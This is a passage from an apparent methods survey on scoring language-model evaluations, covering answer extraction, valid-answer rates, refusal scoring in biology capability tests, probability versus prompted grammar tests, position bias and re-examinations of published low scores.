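| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | not possible | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8B | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 0.5B | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The two xFinder models, which are language models trained to extract answers from replies, agreed most closely with the readers. But every automatic scorer did worse when the tested models wrote freely. The reasoning prompt also told the tested models to end with "Answer:" and a letter, so asking for a format did not make their replies as easy to score automatically as short answers.

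The choice of scorer also affected whether reasoning appeared to help. With pattern matching, the models' mean accuracy was 57.6% when they reasoned first and 57.7% when they gave only a fixed-format answer. With the larger xFinder model as the scorer, the figures were 60.3% and 58.0%.

### What each scorer gets wrong

Pattern matching usually fails because no pattern matches the reply. Molfese and colleagues wrote 18 patterns after looking at sample replies, and still found no match in 5.5% of the replies to prompts without a format instruction and 8.2% of the replies that included reasoning. A pattern can also extract the wrong answer. One of the 18 accepts any capital letter after "Answer: ", so as printed in the paper it would read "Answer: Carbon dioxide" as C, even if carbon dioxide were option B.

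Evaluators also have to decide which match counts when there are several. The last match is usually best when a reply reasons towards an answer, but not when a model continues after answering. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested 28 models, mostly from 2020 to 2023, on questions about cause and effect. Some models answered "Yes", then invented and answered further questions, so a search for the last "Yes" or "No" would have scored the answer to an invented question. This repetition affected 14% of outputs on average, and about 41% of those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

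Letter probabilities have a different weakness, because they may not correspond to anything the model wrote. Molfese and colleagues obtained them by adding "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn and comparing the probabilities of the letters that could follow. This requires another run with a slightly different prompt, so it is not strictly re-scoring. Without a format instruction, mean accuracy was 58.3% by this method and 57.8% by pattern matching. The totals were close despite many disagreements about individual questions. If the letters are about equally common, a kappa of 74.7 means that the most probable letter differed from the answer the readers found in roughly a fifth of the replies. An evaluator comparing two scorers should therefore count the items on which they differ, as well as comparing the totals.

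A second model used to extract answers can handle unusual wording, but it tends to return an answer even when the reply has none. In one reply, the reasoning was that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which was option A, but the conclusion was "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers classed such contradictions as invalid, while xFinder extracted the final letter. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies with this fault and 1,000 that argued for several answers at once. The larger xFinder model flagged only 1.9% of the contradictory replies and 10.9% of those that argued for several answers. Whether the missed contradictions should count as errors is debatable, since a strict examiner would also mark only the final answer.

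The reader may also answer the question itself, which is more worrying. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder texts that listed the options and stated that one was easy to recognise as correct, without saying which, so the right output was "no valid answer". On the MMLU questions, the 8-billion-parameter version chose a letter for 58.9% of these texts, and that letter was correct 68.2% of the time, so the reader was using its own knowledge.

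This could turn a near-chance score into false evidence of ability. Suppose a model guesses on 70% of four-option questions and writes nothing usable on the rest, so its true score is 17.5%. If the reader treated the unusable replies as xFinder treated those texts, it would add about 12 points and report almost 30%, which is clearly above chance on 1,000 questions. The texts were designed to mislead the reader, so ordinary replies should inflate the score less. An evaluator can test for this inflation by including replies that contain no answer as controls.

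### Sorting the outputs

A changed score shows that two scorers disagree, but the evaluator has to read some outputs to find out why. It helps to sort them into classes. The table shows an invented run of 500 four-option questions, with examples for the planet question:

| Class | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | "C" | 210 |
| Valid and wrong | "A" | 90 |
| Unreadable | "It is the smallest of the four." | 120 |
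| Cut off | Reasoning that stops before an answer | 60 |
| Refused | "I can't help with this question." | 20 |

The valid-answer rate is (210 + 90)/500, or 60%, and the raw score is 210/500, or 42%. The evaluator can raise the length limit for cut-off outputs, but unreadable ones need a closer look. A person could work out that the example output means C, because Mercury is the smallest of the four planets, but a search for letters would miss it. If many unreadable outputs contain a clear answer, the evaluator should improve the scorer and recalculate the rate.

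Some outputs contain no usable answer, even for a careful reader. Readers in the study by Molfese and colleagues found 58 of these among 1,000 outputs: 23 contradicted themselves, 15 hit the 512-token limit, 12 did not engage with the options, 6 were refusals and 2 attached the wrong letter to an option's text. Half of the 58 came from the prompt that asked for reasoning, where 11.6% of replies were invalid, compared with 2% for the prompt with a fixed answer format.

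An evaluator has to look at the whole set of outputs to see that a model always gives the same answer. Chen and colleagues counted 153 cases in which a model answered "yes" to every question in a task and 77 in which it always answered "no". In another 61 cases, the model gave the probability 0.1234 every time. The prompt had used that number as an example of the required format, and some models, including GPT-4, copied it. The valid-answer rate would have been 100% in all of these cases.

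The rate is also a poor guide to a model's capability. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 2 failed to follow the answer instructions in 64.9% of outputs, compared with 4.7% for OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. These models are long out of date, but the comparison shows how a strict scorer could rank models by how they phrase their answers.

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the valid-answer rate, called "instructional accuracy", to decide which tasks are suitable for studying how models process instructions. If the task is to say whether an animal can fly, "no" is a valid but wrong answer for an eagle, while "brown" is not a valid answer.

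Evaluators should report the rate separately for each model, task and prompt, because an average can hide an almost complete failure. Karmakar and Chatterjee also asked models how confident they were. After one wording of the original question, only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies about SST-2 contained a readable number. After the three other direct-answer wordings, between 29% and 100% of its replies did, depending on the task. Averaging everything would have given a rate of 60% to 70%.

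### Correcting accuracy for unreadable answers

If re-scoring still leaves some answers unreadable, an evaluator can try to estimate what the accuracy would have been without them. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, give a formal version of the correction described earlier, which divides the score by the valid-answer rate, v. In the invented run, this gives 42%/60%, or 70%. Do and colleagues call an estimate reliable if its margin of error is small enough, which requires

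v ≥ 1 / (1 + n · (ε / (t · s))²)

Here n is the number of questions, ε is the largest acceptable error, s is the standard deviation of the scores on the readable answers, and t is a constant of about 2 for 95% confidence. With 500 questions and an acceptable error of 5 points, the invented run would need a valid-answer rate of about 39%, so its rate of 60% is high enough.

But the condition allows only for sampling error, and the estimate still assumes that the unreadable answers would have been right as often as the readable ones. Without that assumption, the true accuracy in the invented run could be anywhere from 42%, if all 200 unreadable answers were wrong, to 82%, if they were all right. If the model had guessed on those questions, it would be 52%.

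The results of Molfese and colleagues allow a rough check of the assumption. When the models reasoned first, pattern matching gave 57.6% accuracy and found no answer in 8.2% of replies. The correction would raise the score to 62.7%, but the larger xFinder model gave only 60.3%. If the two scorers agreed wherever pattern matching found an answer, about a third of the missed replies were right, compared with 63% of the others. The correction would then add almost twice as many points as it should.

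The estimate is also least useful when format failures are most severe. Do and colleagues set it to zero if no output follows the format, even though the true accuracy is then unknown. In their multiple-choice tests, Mistral 7B had an average estimated accuracy of 58.69% when it had to give a letter and 4.22% when it had to give the option's text. The gap is good evidence that the required format affected measured performance, but the 4.22% is a poor measure of what the model knew. By Do and colleagues' own criterion, 30% of the multiple-choice estimates were unreliable.

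### Refusals in tests of dangerous abilities

A model can refuse to answer a question precisely when it has dangerous knowledge. If the harness counts refusals as wrong, safety training can make a model look less capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) deals with this by reporting, for some biology tests, both the ordinary score and an upper bound that counts every refusal as correct.

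| Test | Ordinary score | Refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments, 322 questions | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Correcting laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |

The thresholds are estimated scores for an expert at the 80th percentile. The gaps between the scores imply that Astra refused about 7% of the virology questions and 4% of the protocol ones. Dividing by the share of questions it did not refuse would give about 60% and 43%. Astra is above the threshold on the virology test and below it on the protocol test whichever score is used, so the way refusals are scored does not affect either result.

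How refusals are scored matters more when a model refuses often. A model that declined every question would get 0% by the ordinary score and 100% by the adjusted one, and neither score would measure its knowledge. OpenAI reports that Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training. The adjusted score can therefore rise because the model has become more cautious.

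The upper bound also depends on recognising refusals. OpenAI uses automated probes to detect them, but its models sometimes respond to a risky request with a safe partial answer instead of openly refusing. If the probes miss such an answer and the grader marks it wrong, the upper bound can be too low. An evaluator with access to a version of the model that has no refusal training could put the refused questions to that version. This would test the ability more directly, but it would be a new run with a different model, not a re-scoring of the same outputs.

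## Comparing prompted answers with sentence probabilities

Re-scoring helps only if the saved output contains an answer. When a model cannot use the question at all, the evaluator needs a measurement that doesn't involve asking one. To test grammar, the evaluator can compare the probabilities the model gives to a correct sentence and an incorrect one. A model that has learned the grammatical rule should usually give the correct sentence a higher probability.

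### Two ways to measure the same knowledge

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) measures the same knowledge in two ways. It uses minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ only in the feature being tested, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The direct method compares the probabilities of the two sentences. The prompted method shows the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, asks which is better English, and compares the probabilities of "1" and "2". Neither method requires the harness to extract an answer from text, but the prompted result also depends on whether the model can understand the question, compare the sentences and express the result as a number.

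Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, and three models from the GPT-3 family on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Reading probabilities directly from the models nearly always gave the best results. The less a prompt resembled next-word prediction, the more weakly its results correlated with the direct ones. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge being tested.

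Developmental psychologists call this extra difficulty task demands. A young child may fail a test because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to see whether these demands hurt weaker models more. The gap between the direct and prompted results was generally larger for the smaller models. On word prediction, the gap also narrowed as a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained. The evidence is weaker for grammar, where the link with size was only just significant (p = 0.046) and the Pythia and OLMo models of all sizes stayed close to chance when prompted.

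The advantage of using sentence probabilities can reverse in larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Models below 70 billion scored higher when sentence probabilities were compared, and the larger ones scored higher when prompted. Even when both methods gave high scores, they often disagreed about individual pairs, and Cohen's kappa was only about 0.25.

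Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended the comparison to 101 languages, using pairs that test whether verbs agree with their subjects. The table shows average accuracy for two of their models:

| Model | Version | By probability | When asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Base | 80.9% | 54.5% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 57.3% |
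| Gemma 4 31B | Base | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 76.1% | 82.3% |

An evaluator who only prompted Llama 3 8B would have concluded that it knew very little about agreement in most of these languages. After instruction tuning, Gemma 4 31B shows the reverse pattern, with a higher score when prompted, but mainly because its probability score fell by more than nine points while its prompted score fell by two. Chen and Jumelet scored base models on the bare sentences and tuned models on the same sentences inside the chat template, so the template may account for part of the drop. Adding a short introduction in the language being tested raised the tuned model's probability score to 78.1%, so probability scores depend on the text around the sentence even though no question is asked.

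The comparison reveals little hidden knowledge in languages the models know poorly. In the 36 languages with the least text on the web, the largest tuned model of each family averaged only 62.5% when scored by sentence probability. A low prompted score in one of these languages is therefore more likely to reflect missing knowledge than the same score in Spanish.

### Nineteen models and 1,444 Ukrainian pairs

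These studies either asked each question in one order or combined the two orders into a single score, so they don't report how often a model changed its answer when the sentences swapped places. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) measured this for 19 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Its 1,444 pairs cover six features of standard Ukrainian, with subject–verb agreement as a control that models should find easy. Two of the three researchers, both native speakers, independently checked a quarter of the pairs without seeing the answer key and dropped one group of items that both judged faulty.

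In the prompted test, the model saw the sentences labelled A and B and a question, in Ukrainian, about which one followed the standard norm. The harness compared the log probabilities of the two letters. If ℓ⁺ is the letter of the correct sentence and ℓ⁻ the letter of the other, the margin for a prompt q is

m(q) = log P(ℓ⁺ | q) − log P(ℓ⁻ | q)

The harness asked about each pair in both orders and counted the model as right if the average of the two margins was above zero. The table shows ten of the 19 models:

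| Model | Type | By probability | When asked | Order consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Base | 68.4% | 52.8% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Instruction-tuned | 64.0% | 60.5% | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 73.6% | 73.8% | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Base | 62.8% | 68.1% | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction-tuned | 65.1% | 67.0% | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Instruction-tuned | 76.6% | 73.1% | 0.67 |
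| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 80.1% | 84.6% | 0.19 |
| Lapa 12B | Base, adapted to Ukrainian | 88.9% | 75.8% | 0.00 |
| Lapa 12B | Instruction-tuned, adapted | 88.6% | 98.6% | 0.57 |
| MamayLM 4B | Instruction-tuned, adapted | 86.8% | 86.7% | 0.76 |

Order consistency averaged 0.242 across the 19 models and was below 0.05 for ten of them. Random guessing would give about 0.5, so those ten were position-locked, meaning they almost always chose the same position even when the options were swapped.

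The results from Babarytskyi and colleagues suggest that a model needs both instruction tuning and a certain size to answer this kind of question by content, although they conclude that tuning separates the usable models from the rest and size does not. No base model reached a consistency of 0.2, even at 12 billion parameters, while the tuned Gemma 3 4B reached 0.67. But three of the ten position-locked models were also instruction-tuned, and all three were small. Among the tuned Qwen models, consistency rose from 0.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.25 at 3 billion and 0.66 at 7 billion.

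Five of the six models tested both before and after tuning had lower probability scores after tuning, with Llama-3.2-1B falling from 68.4% to 57.8%. The tuned models were better at answering questions about the norm but no more likely to follow it.

These results all come from one question template without solved examples. Babarytskyi and colleagues note that adding a few solved examples might raise consistency. They also compressed most models above 3 billion parameters to 4-bit precision, so differences of a few points between models may not be meaningful.

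### How a position preference cancels out

The base version of Gemma 3 12B had the third-highest prompted score in the study, 84.6%, but chose the same sentence in both orders on only 19% of pairs. Babarytskyi and colleagues regard the high score as an arithmetical result of a strong position preference rather than a sign of competence, though their own equations suggest a different explanation.

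Suppose that the model's margin is the sum of a preference for a position and a preference for a sentence. Let b be the strength of its preference for the letter A, and c the strength of its preference for the correct sentence. If the correct sentence is A in the first order and B in the second, the margins are

m₁ = b + c
m₂ = −b + c

and their average is c. The position preference cancels out, however strong it is. If b is 3 and c is 0.5, for example, the margins are 3.5 and −2.5. The model answers A both times, so it is inconsistent, but the average margin is 0.5 and the harness counts the pair as correct. A model with a strong position preference and no knowledge would have values of c scattered around zero, and would score about 50%.

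Gemma 3 12B was right on every pair it answered consistently, about 277 of the 1,444. To reach 84.6% overall, it must also have been right on about 945 of the other 1,167, or 81%. Guessing cannot plausibly explain a result that far above 50%. If the harness had counted letters instead of averaging margins, each inconsistent pair would have counted as half right, and the total would have been only 59.6%. The adapted Lapa base model is a more extreme case, with zero consistency. Counting letters would therefore have given it 50%, but its averaged margins favoured the correct sentence on 75.8% of pairs. Both models could apparently identify the correct sentence much better than their individual answers showed.

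This reading assumes that the two preferences add up and that b is the same in both orders. Even without those assumptions, a positive average margin supports the weaker conclusion that the letter probabilities carry information about the sentences, because the average is positive exactly when the model leans further towards A with the correct sentence in position A than with the incorrect one there. This doesn't establish what kind of information it is, and the model might be favouring the more familiar wording rather than applying a rule.

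Other researchers use the same assumption to correct for position preferences. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* treats the probability of a letter as a prior preference for that letter multiplied by a belief about the option's content, so the logarithms of the two add. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, prove that averaging log probabilities over all rotations of a list removes an additive position preference exactly. They also tested the assumption on 11 open models and two classification tasks with 20 options. Before averaging, reversing the list changed about 33% of answers. If the assumption were exact, averaging would have reduced this to zero, but 14% of answers still changed on one task and 18% on the other. Even so, accuracy rose for all 11 models on both tasks, by about six to seven points on average.

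However, answers that are stable after averaging are not necessarily right. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that averaging an order with its reversal can reduce answer changes partly by making the model consistently choose the same wrong option.

Llama-3.2-1B scored 52.8% when asked, with a 95% interval of about 50.2% to 55.4%. Many pairs share a sentence frame, so the real uncertainty is larger and the score is hard to distinguish from guessing. The model's position lock cannot explain the low score, because averaging has already removed the position preference. Swapping the sentences evidently moved its letter probabilities in almost random directions. But it scored 92% on the control pairs by sentence probability, so it had learned the rule and could not apply it when asked. Its low prompted score is therefore a format failure that reading the letter probabilities doesn't fix.

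Counting only which letter a model chooses can make such a failure look more complete than it is. Hu and Frank averaged a model's success over the two orders, so a model that always chose the same position would score exactly 50% on their grammar test, regardless of its margins. This may explain some of the near-chance scores of the Pythia and OLMo models they tested. Song and colleagues averaged the margins instead, using essentially the same formula as the Ukrainian study.

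Babarytskyi and colleagues recommend interpreting prompted accuracy only for models that reach a stated consistency, and set their own threshold at 0.6. This is sensible if the harness records letters, but too strict if it averages margins. Only four of the 19 models met the threshold. Three of them showed no significant difference between the two methods, and Gemma 3 4B did slightly better by sentence probability. Across all 19 models, 13 did better by sentence probability and six did better when prompted. Scoring only the consistent pairs is no substitute for excluding inconsistent models, because a model answers consistently only when its preference for a sentence outweighs its preference for a position. These tend to be its easiest pairs, which may be why Gemma 3 12B got all of its consistent pairs right.

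### A below-chance score that was real

Ukrainian names have a special form, called the vocative, for addressing someone. The standard way to tell a man called Oleh to come in is "Olezhe, zaidy", while "Oleh, zaidy" uses the ordinary form of the name. When scored by sentence probability, the 19 models averaged 15.3% on 300 such pairs, against 95.1% on the control. The 16 models without Ukrainian adaptation averaged 7.9% on the vocative pairs.

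A reversed answer key is unlikely to explain a score this far below 50%, because the two native speakers found no faulty items among the 30 vocative pairs they checked. Length is a more serious possibility, because the vocative forms average about half a token longer, which lowers their probability. When Babarytskyi and colleagues divided each sentence's log probability by its number of tokens, the average rose to 32.3%, so length explains part of the result, but the score is still well below chance after the correction.

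The adapted models provide the best evidence. Lapa 12B is Gemma 3 12B with further training on Ukrainian text, and the researchers loaded both in the same way and tested them on the same pairs:

| Feature | Gemma 3 12B | Lapa 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement (control) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adjective agreement | 97.0% | 99.3% |
| Form of a noun after a number | 93.7% | 98.3% |
| Case required by a verb | 78.3% | 78.3% |
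| Expressions copied from Russian | 85.3% | 95.1% |
| Vocative | 26.7% | 56.0% |

The vocative score more than doubled. If the answer key had been reversed, better knowledge of Ukrainian would have lowered it. MamayLM improved similarly on the tuned Gemma 3 4B, scoring 51.0% against 24.7%. The improved scores are still close to 50%, but with the correction for length Lapa 12B reached 95.0%, while the models without adaptation averaged 22.7%. That correction favours longer sentences for every model, though it may overstate what Lapa knows. The low scores of the unadapted models therefore reflect a real preference for the wrong form.

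A model can prefer the wrong form in its own text and still be able to identify the right one. The instruction-tuned Lapa model scored about 58% on the vocative by probability. When asked, it was right on 98.6% of all pairs, which is about 20 errors. Even if all of those errors were on vocative pairs, it identified the correct vocative form at least 93% of the time. Probability reflects what people write as well as what the standard prescribes. Among the expressions copied from Russian, the hardest items were those whose non-standard form is common in everyday Ukrainian, and Ukrainian training barely changed the results on some of them.

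The same study nearly produced false low scores. Gemma 3 was trained in a number format that the researchers' graphics cards did not support. In the 16-bit format available, some internal values of the three 12-billion-parameter models grew too large to represent, and all 1,444 log probabilities came back as NaN ("not a number"). The software raised no error. Testing whether one NaN is greater than another always returns false, so a harness that recorded the results unchecked would have given each model 0%. Babarytskyi and colleagues noticed the problem and ran the models in a 32-bit format, where they were three of the four best in the study by probability. Probability scoring leaves no written answers to read, so an evaluator has to check that the numbers are valid.

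### Where asking works better

The vocative results of the tuned Lapa model suggest that probability scoring can also underestimate a model. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a wider gap with sentences whose appropriateness depends on emphasis. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural reply, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. Pasternak tested 17 instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

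All 17 models beat chance when scored by sentence probability. Small models did much worse when prompted to choose between the two sentences, in line with the earlier studies. But the three largest Gemma 4 models did far better when prompted than when scored by probability, with at least one of the two wordings of the question. Gemma 4 31B had the highest score in the experiment, 95.3%, and reached 91.7% with the other wording. Like the Ukrainian study, Pasternak combined log probabilities from both orders of the sentences, so a position preference would largely cancel out.

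Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce emphasis unless the conversation already contains some. Both sentences in a pair are then improbable as output, which makes the small difference due to grammar harder to detect. When the sentences are part of a question, the model doesn't have to produce them.

To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual marks with random strings of symbols, as in `Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday`, which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but it fell more for probability, even after adjusting for the initial scores. Choosing between sentences significantly beat probability in 12 cases, up from five. These results support the explanation, but they cover only one linguistic phenomenon.

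Asking for a yes-or-no verdict on one sentence at a time worked less well. With the random symbols, these scores stayed close to chance, while all 17 models still scored above chance when measured by sentence probabilities. An evaluator who used only yes-or-no questions would have missed an ability that the larger models showed with both other methods. The choice of which method better reflects what a model can do is partly a matter of definition, but when a model clearly succeeds with one method, it is hard to attribute its near-chance score on the other to missing knowledge.

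### When swapping the options hides the problem

An evaluator who sees only the answer letters cannot average margins but can still swap the options, which is called counterbalancing. The position preference then no longer cancels in the same way. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show how this can mislead. They gave nine commercial models 18 dilemmas with no right answer, such as fairness against loyalty, and collected 40 answers to each, with the options swapped in half of them. They measured how firmly a model takes sides by averaging 2 · |P − 0.5| over the dilemmas, where P is the share of answers that favour one side. The result is 0 if the answers to every dilemma split evenly and 1 if the answers to each dilemma all favour one side.

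On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B 20 times out of 20 in both orders. P was therefore exactly 0.5, the value expected of a perfectly balanced model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered B on 95% of all draws and scored 0.06, which an auditor might have reported as neutrality.

Won and colleagues call a dilemma locked if the model's most frequent letter is the same in both orders. This also happens by luck. A model that tosses a coin for every answer would appear locked on about six of the 18 dilemmas, because 20 answers per order leave a lot of room for chance. The 18 locked dilemmas of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the 11 of Opus 4.8 are clearly more than that, but the nine of Claude Sonnet 5 are not. For these three models, the researchers then changed how they reached the model:

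| Model | Original client | Company's own interface | With reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (11 locked) | 0.66 (7 locked) | 0.64 (4 locked) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (9 locked) | 0.79 (5 locked) | 0.67 (3 locked) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 (18 locked) | Not measurable | 0.63 (4 locked) |

The apparent neutrality largely disappeared. For the two Claude models, most of the change came from replacing the original command-line client with the company's own programming interface, before the researchers enabled reasoning. In a separate test, adding an agent-style system prompt was enough to shift both models' choices. The software around a model can therefore cause a position lock, even in models much stronger than those in the Ukrainian study.

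A loose parser can also make a dilemma look locked when it isn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of its 40 answers to one dilemma, and the original parser picked a letter out of the refusals, which created the appearance of a lock. The lock disappeared under a stricter rule that accepted only replies beginning with A or B.

Won and colleagues also examined newer models with reasoning enabled, including Claude Opus 5, and found three or four locked dilemmas for each. Coin tosses would produce about six, so these counts alone do not show that the newer models have a lock, although Won and colleagues take them as a sign that it persists.

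## Published low scores that were later re-examined

### Nested grammar and forty practice trials

In the sentence "The actors that the lawyer near the windows greets are tall", the verb "greets" has to agree with "lawyer", although the other two nouns are plural. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) gave language models the beginnings of such sentences and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of the verb. The models beat chance overall but fell below it on sentences like this one, where only the inner noun is singular. GPT-3 later did no better than chance on the hardest sentences. People had done better in an earlier experiment, so the models seemed unable to handle nested grammar as reliably as people.

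In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) points out that the people had far more preparation than the models. They completed 40 practice trials covering every sentence type and received feedback after each answer, while the models saw only an unfinished sentence. To narrow the gap, Lampinen placed two or eight correct sentences before each test item. The two-sentence prompts contained only short structures, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." The prompts shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test sentences.

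Without a prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did worse than chance in two difficult conditions. With a two-sentence prompt, it made fewer errors than people in every condition, and with an eight-sentence prompt, its error rate stayed below 10% in all of them. Given the same prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model also did better than people. Two short sentences can hardly teach a model how to handle longer ones, so the models must have learned most of what they needed in training.

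Even a prompt of eight sentences without nesting brought Chinchilla's error rate in the hardest condition well below the human rate. Lampinen concludes that the prompt mainly signals that grammatical sentences will follow. Models also learn from hurried forum posts full of mistakes, and the opening of a sentence does not show which kind of text it comes from. Both studies used probability scoring instead of asking the models questions, so probability scoring does not remove the need for context.

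Lampinen also reanalysed the human data. When people first saw the hardest sentences after practice, they were not clearly better than chance. They may have improved with repetition, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.063), and each of the 55 people saw this type of sentence only five times.

The comparison is still imperfect. The people read Italian and could report a violation at any point up to the end of the sentence, while the models had to choose an English verb immediately. Chinchilla had read far more text than any person, so its success does not show that a model could learn nested grammar from a human amount of language. Examples also do not always help this much. Lampinen describes a follow-up in which Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald tested a different task, reasoning about inherited properties, and found that the benefit depended on the model and on whether a misleading shortcut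 was available.

### Asking whether a sentence is correct

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 whether English sentences were grammatical. They asked about each of 80 sentences ten times, and half of the sentences were ungrammatical. The models scored above chance on the grammatical sentences and below chance on the ungrammatical ones. They tended to answer "yes" and often changed their answers when asked again. Eighty people who took the same test did much better, and Dentella and colleagues concluded that such models are not yet suitable as theories of human language.

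A preference for "yes" raises the score on grammatical sentences and lowers it on ungrammatical ones, so neither score alone measures knowledge. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 90% of the grammatical sentences and 60% of the ungrammatical ones. It scores 40% on the ungrammatical sentences, which is below chance, but it still partly distinguishes the two kinds because it answers "yes" more often to the grammatical ones.

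Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) re-examined the same material in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They compared the probabilities that models assigned to matched grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, instead of asking the models whether each sentence was grammatical. Accuracy was high, and the probabilities also reflected finer differences in how acceptable people found the sentences.

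The original team objected in *Reply to Hu et al.* that this applies different standards to people and models. The objection has some merit, because the people judged each sentence alone, which is harder than comparing two versions of it. But it does not justify the conclusion that the models failed to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The high accuracy of the probabilities also does not make the models' stated judgments reliable, so the first study was still relevant to anyone who wanted to use ChatGPT as a grammar checker in 2023.

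### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move.

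Shojaee and colleagues found that models' accuracy fell to zero once puzzles reached a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the solution algorithm made little difference. The researchers interpreted the collapse as a limit on the models' ability to reason.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen argues that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, and points out that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, have no solution. In that puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. A harness that only accepts a solution will score every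 answer to these versions as wrong. When Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the moves, rather than for the moves themselves, they did well on the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs.

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus (2025) answered that output limits cannot explain failures with eight discs, because the required 255 moves fit easily within them. Output limits also do not explain why the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder. Writing a program is a different task from carrying out its steps, particularly for a puzzle whose solution appears in many programming textbooks.

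*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran both puzzles. The models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs when they could give the solution in stages, so output limits did not fully explain the failures. On River Crossing, the models easily solved versions with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable puzzles, which showed that the impossible ones had made the models look much worse than they were.

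The sudden collapse in Tower of Hanoi scores may partly result from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each move right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets all m moves right with probability qᵐ. At 99.9% accuracy per move, it would solve 77% of eight-disc puzzles but only 36% of ten-disc ones. At 99%, it would solve 8% of eight-disc puzzles. A small, constant error rate can thus look like a sudden loss of ability, although it would not make a model write less reasoning.

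Later work supports this explanation. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues divided a 20-disc puzzle into single moves and had several model runs vote on each one. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Language models can therefore supply every step of a very long solution, although in this case software outside the models tracked the position and removed their errors. Whether the model can solve the puzzle depends on whether that software counts as part of it.

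### A low score on judging research proposals

On TASTE, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same AI safety proposal as the experts in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will score within 10.2 points of 50% about 95% of the time. All 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested scored in that range, and the lowest was Gemini 3.1 Pro at 41%. If 19 models guessed independently, the highest score would be about 60% and the lowest about 40% on average, so the overall scores are not clear evidence that any model did more than guess.

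The results for different kinds of pair are more informative. Each proposal answered a research question, and in 18 of the pairs both proposals answered the same one. The table shows accuracy for five models. The first column averages over versions of the test with and without the questions:

| Model | All 92 pairs | Different questions, questions shown | Same question, question shown | Same question, question hidden |
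|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
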